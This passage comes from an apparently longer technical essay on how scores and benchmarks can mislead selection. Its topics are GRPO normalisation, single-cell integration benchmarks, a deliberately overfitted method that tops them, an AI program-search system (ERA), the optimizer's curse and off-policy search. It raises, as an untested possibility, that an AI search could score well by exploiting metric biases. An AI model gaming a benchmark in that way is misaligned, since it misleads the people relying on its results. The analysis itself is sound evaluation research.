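| 4 correct, 4 wrong | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |

Without the division, the totals would be 4 and 1.75, so the division raises the easy question's total from 44% of the evenly split question's total to 66%. Evenly split questions still have the larger total, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates the effect when it describes them as nearly ignored. The single wrong answer in the second group does get a very large advantage, though.

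With large groups, dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a question, is equivalent to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. This result was already known, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) extends it to groups of any size. Improving from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to the transformed score, while improving from 90% to 100% adds 0.64. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on one question and 90% on another therefore has a higher average success rate than a model with 48% and 100% (75% against 74%), but a lower average transformed score (2.14 against 2.34).

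Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They used GRPO and Dr. GRPO to train separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on test problems. Accuracy was similar, so the results don't show that Dr. GRPO improves reasoning. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it also doesn't show how much each contributed.

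If the goal is to maximise the average success rate, the scale should be the same for every answer and every question. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the answer's length. If the size of the updates needs controlling, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch does this without changing the questions' relative weights. Dividing by each question's own standard deviation makes sense only if a gain of a few percentage points is worth more on a nearly solved or nearly hopeless question than on one of middling difficulty.

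## A worked case: scoring methods that merge single-cell data

Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell, and often want to combine measurements from many laboratories. Two cells of the same type may look different only because the laboratories used different protocols or machines. Biologists call these technical differences batch effects, where a batch is a group of cells processed together. Over 200 programs try to remove batch effects, according to *Batch Integration* by Mueller, Luecken and Strobl.

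Nobody has a correct merged dataset to compare the results with. A program's true error would combine the technical differences between laboratories that it leaves in and the biological differences it removes, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A program that changes nothing keeps both kinds of difference, and one that makes every cell identical removes both.

Whether a difference between samples counts as technical or biological is also partly a choice. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, describe lung samples from the airways and from the parenchyma, the tissue where gas exchange takes place. The cells that line blood vessels work differently in the two places. The programs Seurat v3 and BBKNN merged these cells, but Scanorama kept them apart. Merging them suits a broad overview of the lung, but not a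 study of how the two places differ.

### The scIB and OpenProblems scores

Luecken and colleagues ran 16 programs on 13 merging tasks. Their benchmark, scIB, combines up to 14 metrics into one score, and a higher score is better:

$$S = 0.6\,S_{\text{bio}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{batch}}$$

$S_{\text{batch}}$ averages up to five metrics of how well the batches mix, and $S_{\text{bio}}$ averages up to nine metrics of how much biological variation survives the merge. Six of the nine compare the merged data with cell-type labels that biologists had assigned in each batch separately. The other three measure biological variation that the labels don't capture, such as whether cells along a known developmental path are still in the right order.

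The weight of a single metric depends on what a program returns. When all 14 metrics apply, each batch metric has a weight of 0.4/5 = 0.08 and each biology metric 0.6/9 = 0.067. For programs that return only a network linking each cell to its neighbours, scIB can compute as few as three metrics of each kind, which raises the weights to 0.13 and 0.2.

scIB uses min-max scaling within each task. Luecken and colleagues tried standardising each metric by its mean and standard deviation instead, and the overall rankings had a correlation above 0.96 with the original ones. That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but with dozens of entries the top place could still change hands. The check also kept the 0.6 and 0.4.

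*Defining and benchmarking open problems in single-cell analysis* describes OpenProblems, a community benchmark that researchers keep extending. The release discussed here averages 13 metrics over six datasets with equal weights. It scales each metric so that the worst of seven control methods, such as shuffling the cells at random, scores 0 and the best scores 1. Adding a very poor program therefore can't change the order of the others, whereas it could under min-max scaling.

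On nine of the 13 metrics, the best control throws away each cell's measurements and keeps only its cell-type label, in some versions with a little noise added. A program can therefore get full marks on these metrics without preserving any differences among cells with the same label.

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) followed the published scoring procedure and counted any metric that could not be computed as 0. One metric compares which genes vary most before and after merging. It applies only to programs that return a corrected table of gene activity, as Mueller, Luecken and colleagues explain in their notes to a later release. Other programs therefore score 0 on it and lose up to 1/13 of the total because of their output format.

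### Three benchmarks, three winners

*Cross-benchmark meta-analysis* (Mallona, 2026) compares scIB and OpenProblems with an older benchmark from Tran and colleagues (2020). Five methods appear in all three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how these five ranked when Mallona applied one rule to all three and pooled the results.

| Method | Rank in Tran | Rank in scIB | Rank in OpenProblems | Rank under one rule |
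|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComBat | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmony | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| fastMNN | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Scanorama | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| LIGER | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The reported rankings have a mean pairwise correlation of −0.10, but the pairs differ widely. Based on the ranks in the table, the correlation is 0.6 between scIB and OpenProblems, −0.6 between Tran and scIB, and −0.3 between Tran and OpenProblems. OpenProblems modelled its task on scIB, and Luecken worked on both, so it is not surprising that these two rankings agree more.

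Mallona's rule uses four metrics that the benchmarks share. Two concern biology. ARI measures how well clusters in the merged data match the cell-type labels, and the silhouette (ASW) measures whether each cell is closer to its own type than to the nearest other type. The other two, kBET and LISI, measure how well the batches mix in each cell's neighbourhood. The rule ranks the five methods on each metric and weights the metrics equally. Agreement between the benchmarks then rises from near zero to what Mallona calls moderate. ComBat, the best of the five in OpenProblems, comes last in the pooled order.

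Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the choice of metrics, scales and weights. But with only five methods, even a correlation of −0.6 is unremarkable, because the correlation between two random orders of five has a standard deviation of 0.5. Mallona also had to reconstruct some of the reported ranks. Better agreement doesn't show that the new order is more accurate, because three benchmarks that use the same four metrics will also share those metrics' faults.

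The benchmarks mostly used different datasets, which could also explain part of the disagreement. The exception is a set of five human pancreas studies that both Tran and scIB used. Under Mallona's rule, Harmony came first in both versions of the pancreas data, but the correlation between the two orders was only 0.46. LIGER's average rank was 2 in Tran's version and 4 in scIB's, and the reverse was true of fastMNN. Because the underlying studies were the same, the difference must come from how the two teams prepared the data, ran the methods or computed the metrics.

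Mallona then calculated the smallest change to a single weight that would replace each winner. Each weight starts at 0.25. Suppose the leader is ahead of a rival by $D$ in the total, but the rival is ahead by $t$ on one metric. Raising that metric's weight by $D/t$ brings them level. For example, if $D$ is 0.2 and $t$ is 2, the weight has to rise by 0.1. Lowering the weight of a metric on which the leader is ahead works the same way.

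| Benchmark | Leader under the rule | Method that overtakes it | Metric | Change in weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenProblems | fastMNN | Harmony | Silhouette | 0.114 |
| Tran | Harmony | LIGER | Silhouette | 0.239 |
| scIB | fastMNN | LIGER | LISI | 0.902 |

In OpenProblems, changing the silhouette's weight by less than half replaces the leader. In Tran, the change must be almost as large as the weight itself. In scIB, no possible change is enough, because the weight would have to go above 1 or below 0. These figures are for changing only one weight, and smaller changes to several weights at once might also replace the leader. They also concern the leaders under Mallona's rule, so they don't show how secure ComBat's reported first place was.

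### What the silhouette misses

The silhouette therefore matters a good deal to who wins, but Rautenstrauch and Ohler, in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (2025), argue that it is unsuitable for this job. Statisticians designed it for choosing the number of clusters in a single dataset. For one cell,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the cell's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. If the groups are cell types, a high value is good because it means that the types are well separated. To measure batch removal, benchmarks use batches as the groups, one cell type at a time, and score $1 - |s|$. Overlapping batches then get a score near 1.

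The score can be misleading because $b$ depends only on the nearest other group. Suppose cells of one type come from four batches, two from each of two hospitals. Cells from the same hospital are typically 1 apart and cells from different hospitals 10 apart. The nearest other batch is always the one from the same hospital, so $a = b = 1$, $s = 0$ and the score is a perfect 1, although the hospitals are still far apart. If $b$ is instead the average over all three other batches, it rises to 7, so $s$ is 0.86 and the score falls to 0.14. Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose a corrected metric that averages over all the other batches and also measures distance differently.

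They tested the original metric on real data at several stages, from unmerged to carefully merged, where they had good reason to expect a particular order. On four batches from two sites, it ranked some of the worse results above better ones. In an atlas of breast cells it reversed the order entirely, and in a lung atlas it got the order right, but the scores differed only slightly. The cell-type version barely distinguished unmerged from poorly merged data in the two-site example, but ranked the breast data correctly. It also gives higher scores to compact, round groups, though there is no biological reason for a cell type to have that shape.

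Three of the 13 OpenProblems metrics are silhouettes, and together they make up 23% of the score. In scIB, silhouettes make up 21% of the score when all the metrics apply.

Other metrics have weaknesses too. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE*, published in April 2026, Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues tested widely used metrics on scenarios that each posed one difficulty, such as batches of very different composition, cell types that appear in only some batches, or groups of unusual shape. They identified the conditions under which each metric succeeds or fails.

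Myradov and colleagues then designed a metric, sBEE, which worked across their scenarios. It combines measures of the distances between batches and the mix of batches around each cell. According to scib-metrics' documentation of *scib_metrics.sbee*, it takes the harmonic mean of the two, so a good value on one can't make up for a bad value on the other. For example, values of 1 and 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55. Since they designed sBEE in response to the failures they had found, its success on the same kinds of scenario is only modest evidence that it will work elsewhere. Because sBEE measures mixing, it also can't show whether a program has removed too much biological variation.

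### A method built to expose the score

Better versions of the existing metrics would still miss whatever none of them measures. Wang, Leskovec and Regev demonstrated this in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands* (2025) by building Islander, a method that nobody should use. It is a small neural network that learns to predict each cell's type from its gene activity. They trained it on the same cells and labels that the metrics would use, deliberately overfitting it as much as possible, and took the 16 numbers in its last hidden layer as the merged data.

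They compared Islander with 13 other methods on 11 atlases containing 3.5 million cells, and it had the best overall score on every atlas. The table shows some of the results for a fetal lung atlas. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the data but is not designed to remove batch effects.

| Method | Biology | Batch removal | Overall, 144 cell types | Overall, 14 broader types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
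| Islander (one of three runs) | 0.849 | 0.617 | 0.756 | 0.523 |
| scANVI | 0.673 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.663 |
| scVI | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Atlas authors' own merging | 0.667 | 0.516 | 0.607 | 0.508 |
| PCA | 0.636 | 0.464 | 0.567 | 0.557 |

Islander ranked first because of its biology score, but it distorted the biology in the data. The lung contains several kinds of fibroblast, a connective-tissue cell, that form a continuum. The atlas's own version kept this continuum, but Islander split it into separate clusters. It also broke up the gradual change from earlier to later weeks of development. The positions of the clusters were largely arbitrary. Across three runs with nearly equal scores, 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest neighbours of one kind of fibroblast.

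Changing the weights would not have helped much. For this atlas, Islander ranks first unless the weight on biology falls below about 0.15. The metrics measure whether cells with the same label are close together and whether batches mix, and Islander scores well on the first regardless of how it changes the relationships between cell types.

Scoring with 14 broader types instead of 144 put Islander below PCA, 0.523 against 0.557. The broader labels group related types together, so splitting those types into islands lowers the score. But the atlas authors' version, which preserved the fibroblast continuum, scored even lower, at 0.508. Broader labels can therefore reveal the problem with Islander, but they don't reliably give higher scores to data that keep a continuum intact.

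The 12 metrics that Wang and colleagues used did not include the three scIB metrics that measure structure beyond the labels. The full scIB set might have penalised Islander for disrupting developmental structure in the data, at least where researchers had already identified a developmental path to check.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new metric, scGraph. It measures the distances between cell types within each batch before merging, averages them over the batches, and compares the result with the distances after merging. Islander had the lowest scGraph score on all 11 atlases. On the fetal lung atlas it scored −0.011, while the methods in the table for which Wang and colleagues give exact figures scored about 0.5 or more. scGraph computes the original distances with PCA, so it may itself be biased towards results that resemble PCA. Wang and colleagues think someone could build a method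 to exploit scGraph too, but that doing so would be harder.

A deliberately built null method is useful well beyond biology. It lets us test a score without knowing the right answer, because we need only a candidate that we know is bad. If the bad candidate wins, the score has a candidate-specific bias large enough to change the winner. If it loses, we learn only that the score detects that particular defect.

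Islander doesn't show that ordinary merging methods distort biology. Most of them never see the labels, so they can't copy them as Islander does.

### An AI search on the OpenProblems score

ERA, the system that Aygün and colleagues built at Google, searches for programs that score well. A language model writes a program, and the system runs it and records its score. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far, favouring those with high scores or few revisions, and prompts the model to improve it. For the merging task, each search produced 500 programs and took about seven hours. The model's instructions included the code for the metrics.

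Aygün and colleagues ran the searches on a separate dataset. They used one sample of 20,000 cells to choose the best program within a search and another to choose between repeated searches. They then tested the selected programs on the six OpenProblems datasets, which contain about 1.7 million human and mouse cells. They treated scANVI as a control and left it out of the comparison because it learns from cell-type labels that the metrics also use.

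Of 87 methods, 40 scored higher than every published method on the leaderboard.

| Starting idea | Methods tested | Above the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, or the description of an existing method | 11 | 6 |
| A combination of two of those 11 | 55 | 29 |
| Ideas from two other AI research tools | 21 | 5 |

ERA's best method scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method. ERA started from a description of BBKNN, which links each cell to its nearest neighbours in every batch. At the 429th attempt, the model added a ComBat correction before the linking step. Aygün and colleagues removed parts of the program one at a time and confirmed that the ComBat step was critical to its score.

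Some of the other comparisons are harder to interpret because missing results count as 0. More than half of the published BBKNN's results are missing from the leaderboard, so its score can't exceed about 0.45 however well it merges cells. ERA's version may have gained part of its lead over the published BBKNN by returning output that more of the metrics could handle. ComBat has few missing results, so the 14% is a fairer comparison.

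ERA's programs did well on six held-out datasets, including two from mice. This rules out the explanation that they succeeded merely by exploiting peculiarities of the cells used in the search, because luck in the search data, the noise $\varepsilon(c)$, doesn't carry over to new cells.

But the candidate-specific bias $d(c)$ can carry over to held-out datasets, because all six datasets use the same 13 metrics, the same kind of labels and the same controls. None of the metrics measures the order of cells along a developmental path, so a program could disrupt that order in every dataset without lowering its score. Adding more held-out datasets of the same kind would not remove this bias.

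Aygün and colleagues report no sign that their programs distort biology, and Islander's example is not evidence that they do. The best program combines two established corrections, neither of which needs cell-type labels, and experts who inspected the code found that nearly all the programs based on existing methods followed the descriptions they had been given. No one has yet tested how much of the 14% would remain on a measure that the search never used, such as scGraph. The code is public, so other researchers could run this test.

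In a useful contrast, Aygün and colleagues also had ERA write programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, and tested them on weeks that the search had not used. ERA's average error was 26, against 29 for the official combined forecast. The test was retrospective and used figures as of May 2025, some of which may have been revised since the forecast dates. But the held-out data contained the actual admissions, so a lower score meant a smaller error in the quantity the forecasters wanted to predict.

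## Searching many candidates: why the winner's score is too good

Each of ERA's searches scored 500 programs and kept the one that scored best. In a search of that size, the winner's score tends to be too good even if the score is unbiased for every candidate. A candidate can come first because it is good or lucky, and most winners are somewhat lucky. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

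### How large the effect is

Suppose the proxy has no bias, so each score is the true error plus noise that averages to zero. As before, $\hat{c}$ is the candidate with the lowest score and $c^*$ the one with the lowest true error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for values to be maximised. For errors it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{E}(\hat{c})] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{E}(c^*)] \;=\; E(c^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[E(\hat{c})]$$

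The first step holds because the winner has the lowest score in every data set. The second holds because $c^*$ doesn't depend on the noise, so its score is right on average. The third holds because no candidate has a lower true error than $c^*$.

On average, then, the winner's true error is at least as high as its score. Smith and Winkler call the difference the expected disappointment. It has two parts, neither of which can be negative:

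$$\mathbb{E}[E(\hat{c}) - \hat{E}(\hat{c})] = \big(E(c^*) - \mathbb{E}[\hat{E}(\hat{c})]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[E(\hat{c})] - E(c^*)\big)$$

The first part is the amount by which the winning score undercuts the best true error. The second is the expected regret.

If all the candidates have the same true error, there is no regret and the disappointment comes entirely from noise. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and independent between candidates. The chance that all $n$ noise terms exceed $v$ is $[1 - \Phi(v)]^n$, where $\Phi(v)$ is the chance that a single one is below $v$. This determines the average of the lowest noise term, which for three candidates is $-3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about −0.85.

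| Number of equal candidates | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gap between the winner's estimated error and its true error. Offsetting this requires halving the noise in the estimates, which takes about four times as much data. Suppose 1,000 classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On 400 held-out cases, the one with the lowest measured error will seem to be wrong only about 14% of the time. On 10,000 cases, that figure rises to about 18.7%.

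Real candidates usually share some of their noise, and the shared part cancels when they are compared. In Smith and Winkler's example, the candidates are plans for developing an oil field, which all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. For equal candidates whose noise has correlation $\rho$, the figures in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected disappointment for ten candidates is 0.77 instead of 1.54.

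### Disappointment without a bad choice

The disappointment can be large even when the search chooses well. The table below shows three candidates whose true errors are evenly spaced, again with independent noise of standard deviation 1.

| Spacing of true errors | Chance of choosing the best | Best true error minus winning score | Expected regret | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
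| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When the candidates are equal, the disappointment is largest and the regret is zero. Regret is highest, at about 0.33, when the spacing is 0.8. As the spacing widens, mistakes become less common but each one adds more error.

The 2006 paper gave the figures in the third column as the expected disappointment. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them with those in the last column and attributed the mistake to a simulation error. The old figures appear to measure the gap between the winner's score and the best candidate's true value, instead of the winner's own true value, which leaves out the regret. At a spacing of 1, the search picks a wrong candidate 27% of the time and loses at least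 1 whenever it does, so the expected regret is at least 0.27. By the decomposition above, the expected disappointment can't be smaller than that, but the 2006 paper gave 0.22.

The curse also affects searches that repeatedly choose between only two options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, considers a decision tree in which one first learns which of several groups a case belongs to and then picks the better-looking of two options. Adding up the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. Suppose a hospital picks one of two equally good treatments for each of 50 patient groups, based on independent estimates with noise $\sigma$. The average of the 50 winning estimates is still too good by $0.56\sigma$, because averaging shrinks random noise by a factor of about seven but doesn't reduce the bias that selection adds to each estimate.

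Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, which does not necessarily lead to bad decisions. That depends largely on whether the candidates' scores are equally noisy.

### When some scores are noisier than others

Suppose 100 candidates each have a true error of 10 and noise of 0.5, and another 100 each have a true error of 11 and noise of 2. The lowest score in the first group is about $10 - 2.51 \times 0.5 = 8.7$ on average, and the lowest in the second is about $11 - 2.51 \times 2 = 6.0$. The search will nearly always choose from the worse group, even though every score is unbiased.

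Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If the true errors are normally distributed among the candidates with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and candidate $c$'s score has noise variance $v_c$, then the best estimate of its true error is

$$\tilde{E}(c) = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_c}\,\big(\hat{E}(c) - m\big)$$

If $v_c$ is the same for every candidate, all the scores shrink by the same factor and their order doesn't change. The candidate with the lowest score is still the best choice, and only its estimate needs correcting.

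In the example, the 200 true errors have a mean of 10.5 and a variance of 0.25. The best precise score has a factor of $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ and moves from 8.7 to 9.6. The best noisy score has a factor of $0.25/4.25 = 0.06$ and moves from 6.0 to 10.2, so the precise candidate now correctly wins.

Shrinkage works because the shrunken estimate is right on average over the true errors that could lie behind the observed scores. This is the relevant average because the person choosing knows the scores and not the true errors. Choosing by the scores therefore adds no further bias. An unbiased raw score, by contrast, is right on average over repeated measurements of one candidate. The shrinkage formula assumes normal distributions, but Vaeth (2025) proves that less precise measurements give estimates closer to the prior mean under much weaker conditions. The prior must be symmetric and log-concave, which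 excludes heavy tails, and the noise must be symmetric with a single peak.

The prior is hard to obtain. Ben-Haim asks where one would get these probability distributions, and some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that recommends the method, raise the same objection. With many candidates, a hierarchical model can estimate the prior from the scores themselves. In the example, the scores have a variance of about 2.375 and the average noise variance is 2.125, which leaves 0.25 as the estimate of $s^2$, the variance of the true errors. Understating the noise variance by 12% would double this estimate, although here the precise candidate would still win.

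Even with the correct $s^2$, the shrunken estimates of 9.6 and 10.2 are lower than the true errors of 10 and 11, because the prior treats quality and noise as unrelated, but in the example the noisier candidates are also worse. Giving each group its own prior mean would fix this. Shrinkage also can't remove a candidate-specific bias that recurs in every data set, because $v_c$ doesn't include it.

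Ben-Haim's remedy uses no probabilities but requires first deciding what error would be acceptable. Each candidate's robustness is then the distance between its score and that limit, divided by a measure of the score's uncertainty. With a limit of 11, the precise candidate has a robustness of $(11 - 8.7)/0.5 = 4.6$ and the noisy one $(11 - 6)/2 = 2.5$. But if the limit is below 9.6, the noisy candidate is more robust, so the choice depends on a limit that may be as hard to justify as a prior.

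### Overfitting a selection criterion

A problem closely related to the optimizer's curse occurs in machine learning. Most learning methods have hyperparameters, settings that control how the model is fitted, and people often choose them by minimising a cross-validation error. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that choosing hyperparameters this way can overfit, just as fitting the model can.

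They generated 1,000 small data sets of 64 cases each from a known distribution, so they could compute the true error. For each data set, they tuned a classifier over 100 steps to reduce its cross-validation error, which fell throughout. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit peculiarities of the sample.

Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance in a selection criterion is at least as important as low bias. If two candidates have true errors of 10 and 11, an unbiased criterion that adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each score picks the worse one 36% of the time. A criterion with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 picks the worse one only 4% of the time, even if it is biased by 0.5 in that candidate's favour. With a bias above 1, it would pick the worse one more than half the time.

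To see whether this matters in practice, they compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version has one scale for all the input variables. The flexible version has a separate scale for each, so it includes the simple version as a special case, and its best setting must be at least as good.

| Data set | Selection score, simple | Selection score, flexible | Test error, simple (%) | Test error, flexible (%) |
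|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7 | 22.8 |
| Waveform | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| German | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| Image | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Lower is better in every column. On eight of the 13 data sets, the flexible version had a better selection score but a higher test error. It was significantly more accurate on only one, the image data, which had 1,300 training cases, compared with 170 for the heart data.

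The same overfitting can distort comparisons between methods. Some researchers tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then cross-validate with those settings fixed, so the test cases have already influenced the model. On breast cancer data, this lowered one classifier's estimated error by 1.2 percentage points, about five times the spread in error among the three classifiers that Cawley and Talbot compared fairly. Another common shortcut is to tune on the first five of many random splits and use the median settings for all of them. This helped most when the selection criterion was noisiest, so it concealed the poor performance of the least reliable tuning method.

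To avoid the problem, Cawley and Talbot suggest stopping the search early, penalising extreme settings, averaging over several settings, or tuning fewer hyperparameters. On very small data sets, they prefer a fully Bayesian approach that averages over all settings instead of selecting one.

### Excess optimism

For some models, statisticians can calculate how much too good the winning score is. Suppose we have $n$ observations, each equal to an unknown mean plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and want to predict a fresh set of observations with the same means. A model's error on the data used to fit it is too low by $2\sigma^2$ for each degree of freedom, which in linear regression is the number of variables. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, adds this amount back:

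$$\text{SURE} = \text{squared fitting error} + 2\sigma^2 \times \text{degrees of freedom}$$

SURE is unbiased for any model chosen in advance, but its minimum over many models is generally too low. Tibshirani and Rosset (*Excess Optimism*, 2016) define excess optimism as the true error of the selected model minus the expected minimum of SURE. They prove that the expected regret cannot exceed it, for the same reason that the expected regret cannot exceed the disappointment.

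Suppose there are 1,000 observations with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 100 uncorrelated variables, none of which is related to the outcome. The best model uses none of them and has a true error of 1,000. Including a variable lowers the fitting error by $z^2$, where $z$ is standard normal, and adds a penalty of 2. A search over all $2^{100}$ subsets therefore includes a variable whenever $z^2 > 2$, which happens 16% of the time. On average, each available variable lowers the winning score by 0.26 and raises the true error by 0.57. The winning score is therefore about 974, while the chosen model's true error is about 1,057. The excess optimism is 0.83 per variable, close to the rough figure of 0.84 that Tibshirani and Rosset credit to Leo Breiman.

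The effect is much smaller if the variables can enter only in a fixed order. With no signal, excess optimism is then at most 20 in these units, however many variables there are. A useless variable lowers the fitting error by 1 on average but adds a penalty of 2, so a long run of them rarely lowers the estimated error, and the search can no longer pick out the ones that happen to fit the noise well. For a family of models that differ only in how strongly they shrink their estimates, the limit is 4, even though the family is infinite. Excess optimism therefore depends on how much the candidates differ as well as how many there are.

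Tibshirani and Rosset found no case of negative excess optimism but could not prove that none exists. The earlier proof does not apply here because it assumed candidates with fixed true errors. In this setting, the same data are used to fit the models and to select among them, so a tuned procedure can have a lower error than any single setting.

Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found a mistake in the analysis of regression on subsets of variables. One equation omitted a term that involves the true signal. The term is zero when there is no signal, so the figures above stand. For the general case, they derived a corrected limit. If $r$ is the lowest risk among the candidates in units of $\sigma^2$ and $N$ is their number, the excess degrees of freedom (excess optimism divided by $2\sigma^2$) are at most a constant times

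$$\sqrt{r \log N} + \log N\,\Big(1 + \max\Big(0, \log\frac{\log N}{r}\Big)\Big)$$

With 1,000 candidates and $r = 10{,}000$, this is about 270, or 2.7% of the risk, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. The original conclusion still holds in a slightly altered form. Selection by SURE does nearly as well as the best candidate when the logarithm of the number of candidates is small compared with the best achievable risk.

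### A thousand trials on an unbiased estimate

Saito and Nomura tested what happens when a long search uses a much noisier estimate. They simulated a recommender with ten possible offers, each of which succeeds or fails with a probability that depends on the visitor. Because they had set these probabilities themselves, they could compute any policy's true reward. They maximised reward, so here an estimate that is too high makes a policy look better than it is.

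An old policy produced 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for validation. In each of 1,000 trials, the search chose a type of prediction model, its settings, and how strongly the new policy should favour the offers with the best predictions. It then trained the policy and estimated its reward on the validation records by inverse propensity scoring, which is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance. The search started from the old policy and kept whichever policy had the highest estimate so far. Saito and Nomura repeated the whole experiment 25 times for each of three old policies.

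| Old policy | Its true reward | Estimated reward during the search | True reward of the selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks offers at random | 0.501 | Rose, and was much too high | Well above the old policy |
| Moderately favours better offers | 0.580 | Rose greatly | Almost unchanged |
| Strongly favours the best offers | 0.719 | Rose greatly | Well below the old policy |

In the third setting, the old policy already earned 97% of the best achievable reward. The search started with that policy and replaced it with a much worse one, while the estimate indicated a large improvement. Nobody could have detected the decline from the records alone. Results were similar with a doubly robust estimate.

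The third setting is so dangerous because the old policy strongly favoured offers that were likely to succeed. It chose each offer with a probability proportional to $e^{20\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the offer's chance of success. If an offer's chance is 0.3 lower than the best offer's, the old policy made it at most $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, of the time. If a new policy always makes this offer, each record of it gets a weight of at least 400. One lucky success among 1,000 records then adds at least 0.4 to the estimated reward.

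Saito and Nomura also prove a limit on how far the winning estimate is likely to exceed the best true reward. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 records, the excess is at most 0.07 with 95% probability if each record contributes between 0 and 1 to the estimate. If contributions can reach 400, the limit rises to 28, which is uninformative because the reward can't exceed 1.

These experiments used the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a popular adaptive search method that learns from earlier trials where high scores are likely and proposes more candidates there. Saito and Nomura compared it with random search, which ignores earlier results. The adaptive method reached higher estimated rewards, but its policies actually performed no better than those from random search in the first two settings, and worse in the third.

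The regret identity shows how this can happen. A more efficient search improves the winner's score, but if it does so by finding a candidate whose proxy score is more inflated, the difference in proxy gaps grows and can cancel the gain. Saito and Nomura measured the overestimates in the middle setting and found that the adaptive method tried policies with badly overestimated values more often than random search did. This happens because neighbouring settings often produce similar policies, whose estimates benefit from the same lucky records, so finding one overestimated policy leads the adaptive search to try others like it.

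### A cautious score and a pull towards the old policy

Saito and Nomura propose two corrections, which can be used together. The first replaces the estimated reward with a lower confidence limit, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error (about 1.28 at the 90% level they use by default). A policy with an estimate of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.02 then scores 0.77, while one with an estimate of 1.10 and a standard error of 0.40 scores 0.59.

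The limit assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is roughly normal, which may not hold in small samples because a few records have very large weights. In a separate check on single policies, the limits failed about as often as intended. But a search covers many policies. If each limit has a 10% chance of being too high, about 100 of 1,000 will be, and the search favors those, so the cautious score reduces the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it.

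The second correction mixes each new policy $\hat{\pi}$ with the old one, $\pi_0$:

$$\pi = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{\pi} + \alpha\,\pi_0$$

The search adjusts $\alpha$ using a significance test after each trial, which compares the mixed policy with the old one. The value of $\alpha$ rises if the old policy keeps winning and falls if it keeps losing. For example, if $\alpha$ starts at 0.5 and the old policy wins 80% of the tests, with the rest undecided, $\alpha$ ends at 0.9. This assumes the old policy's records are informative about its quality, which is reasonable because they measure its reward without any weighting.

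With both corrections, the search no longer ended far below the nearly optimal old policy. In the middle setting, its results varied less and it was less likely to do worse than the old policy. When the old policy was random, the search still found a much better policy but took longer. Removing one correction at a time in the third setting showed that the pull towards the old policy improved the final reward by 23.6%, while the cautious score improved it by only 1.6%. That setting favoured the pull, because the old policy was already close to the best.

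The evidence from real data is weak. On 100,000 records from a fashion retailer, the corrected search produced a policy with an estimated click rate of 0.5214%, compared with 0.5199% for the ordinary search. Both figures are averages over five runs, reported without a margin of error.

### Policies that can pass a test

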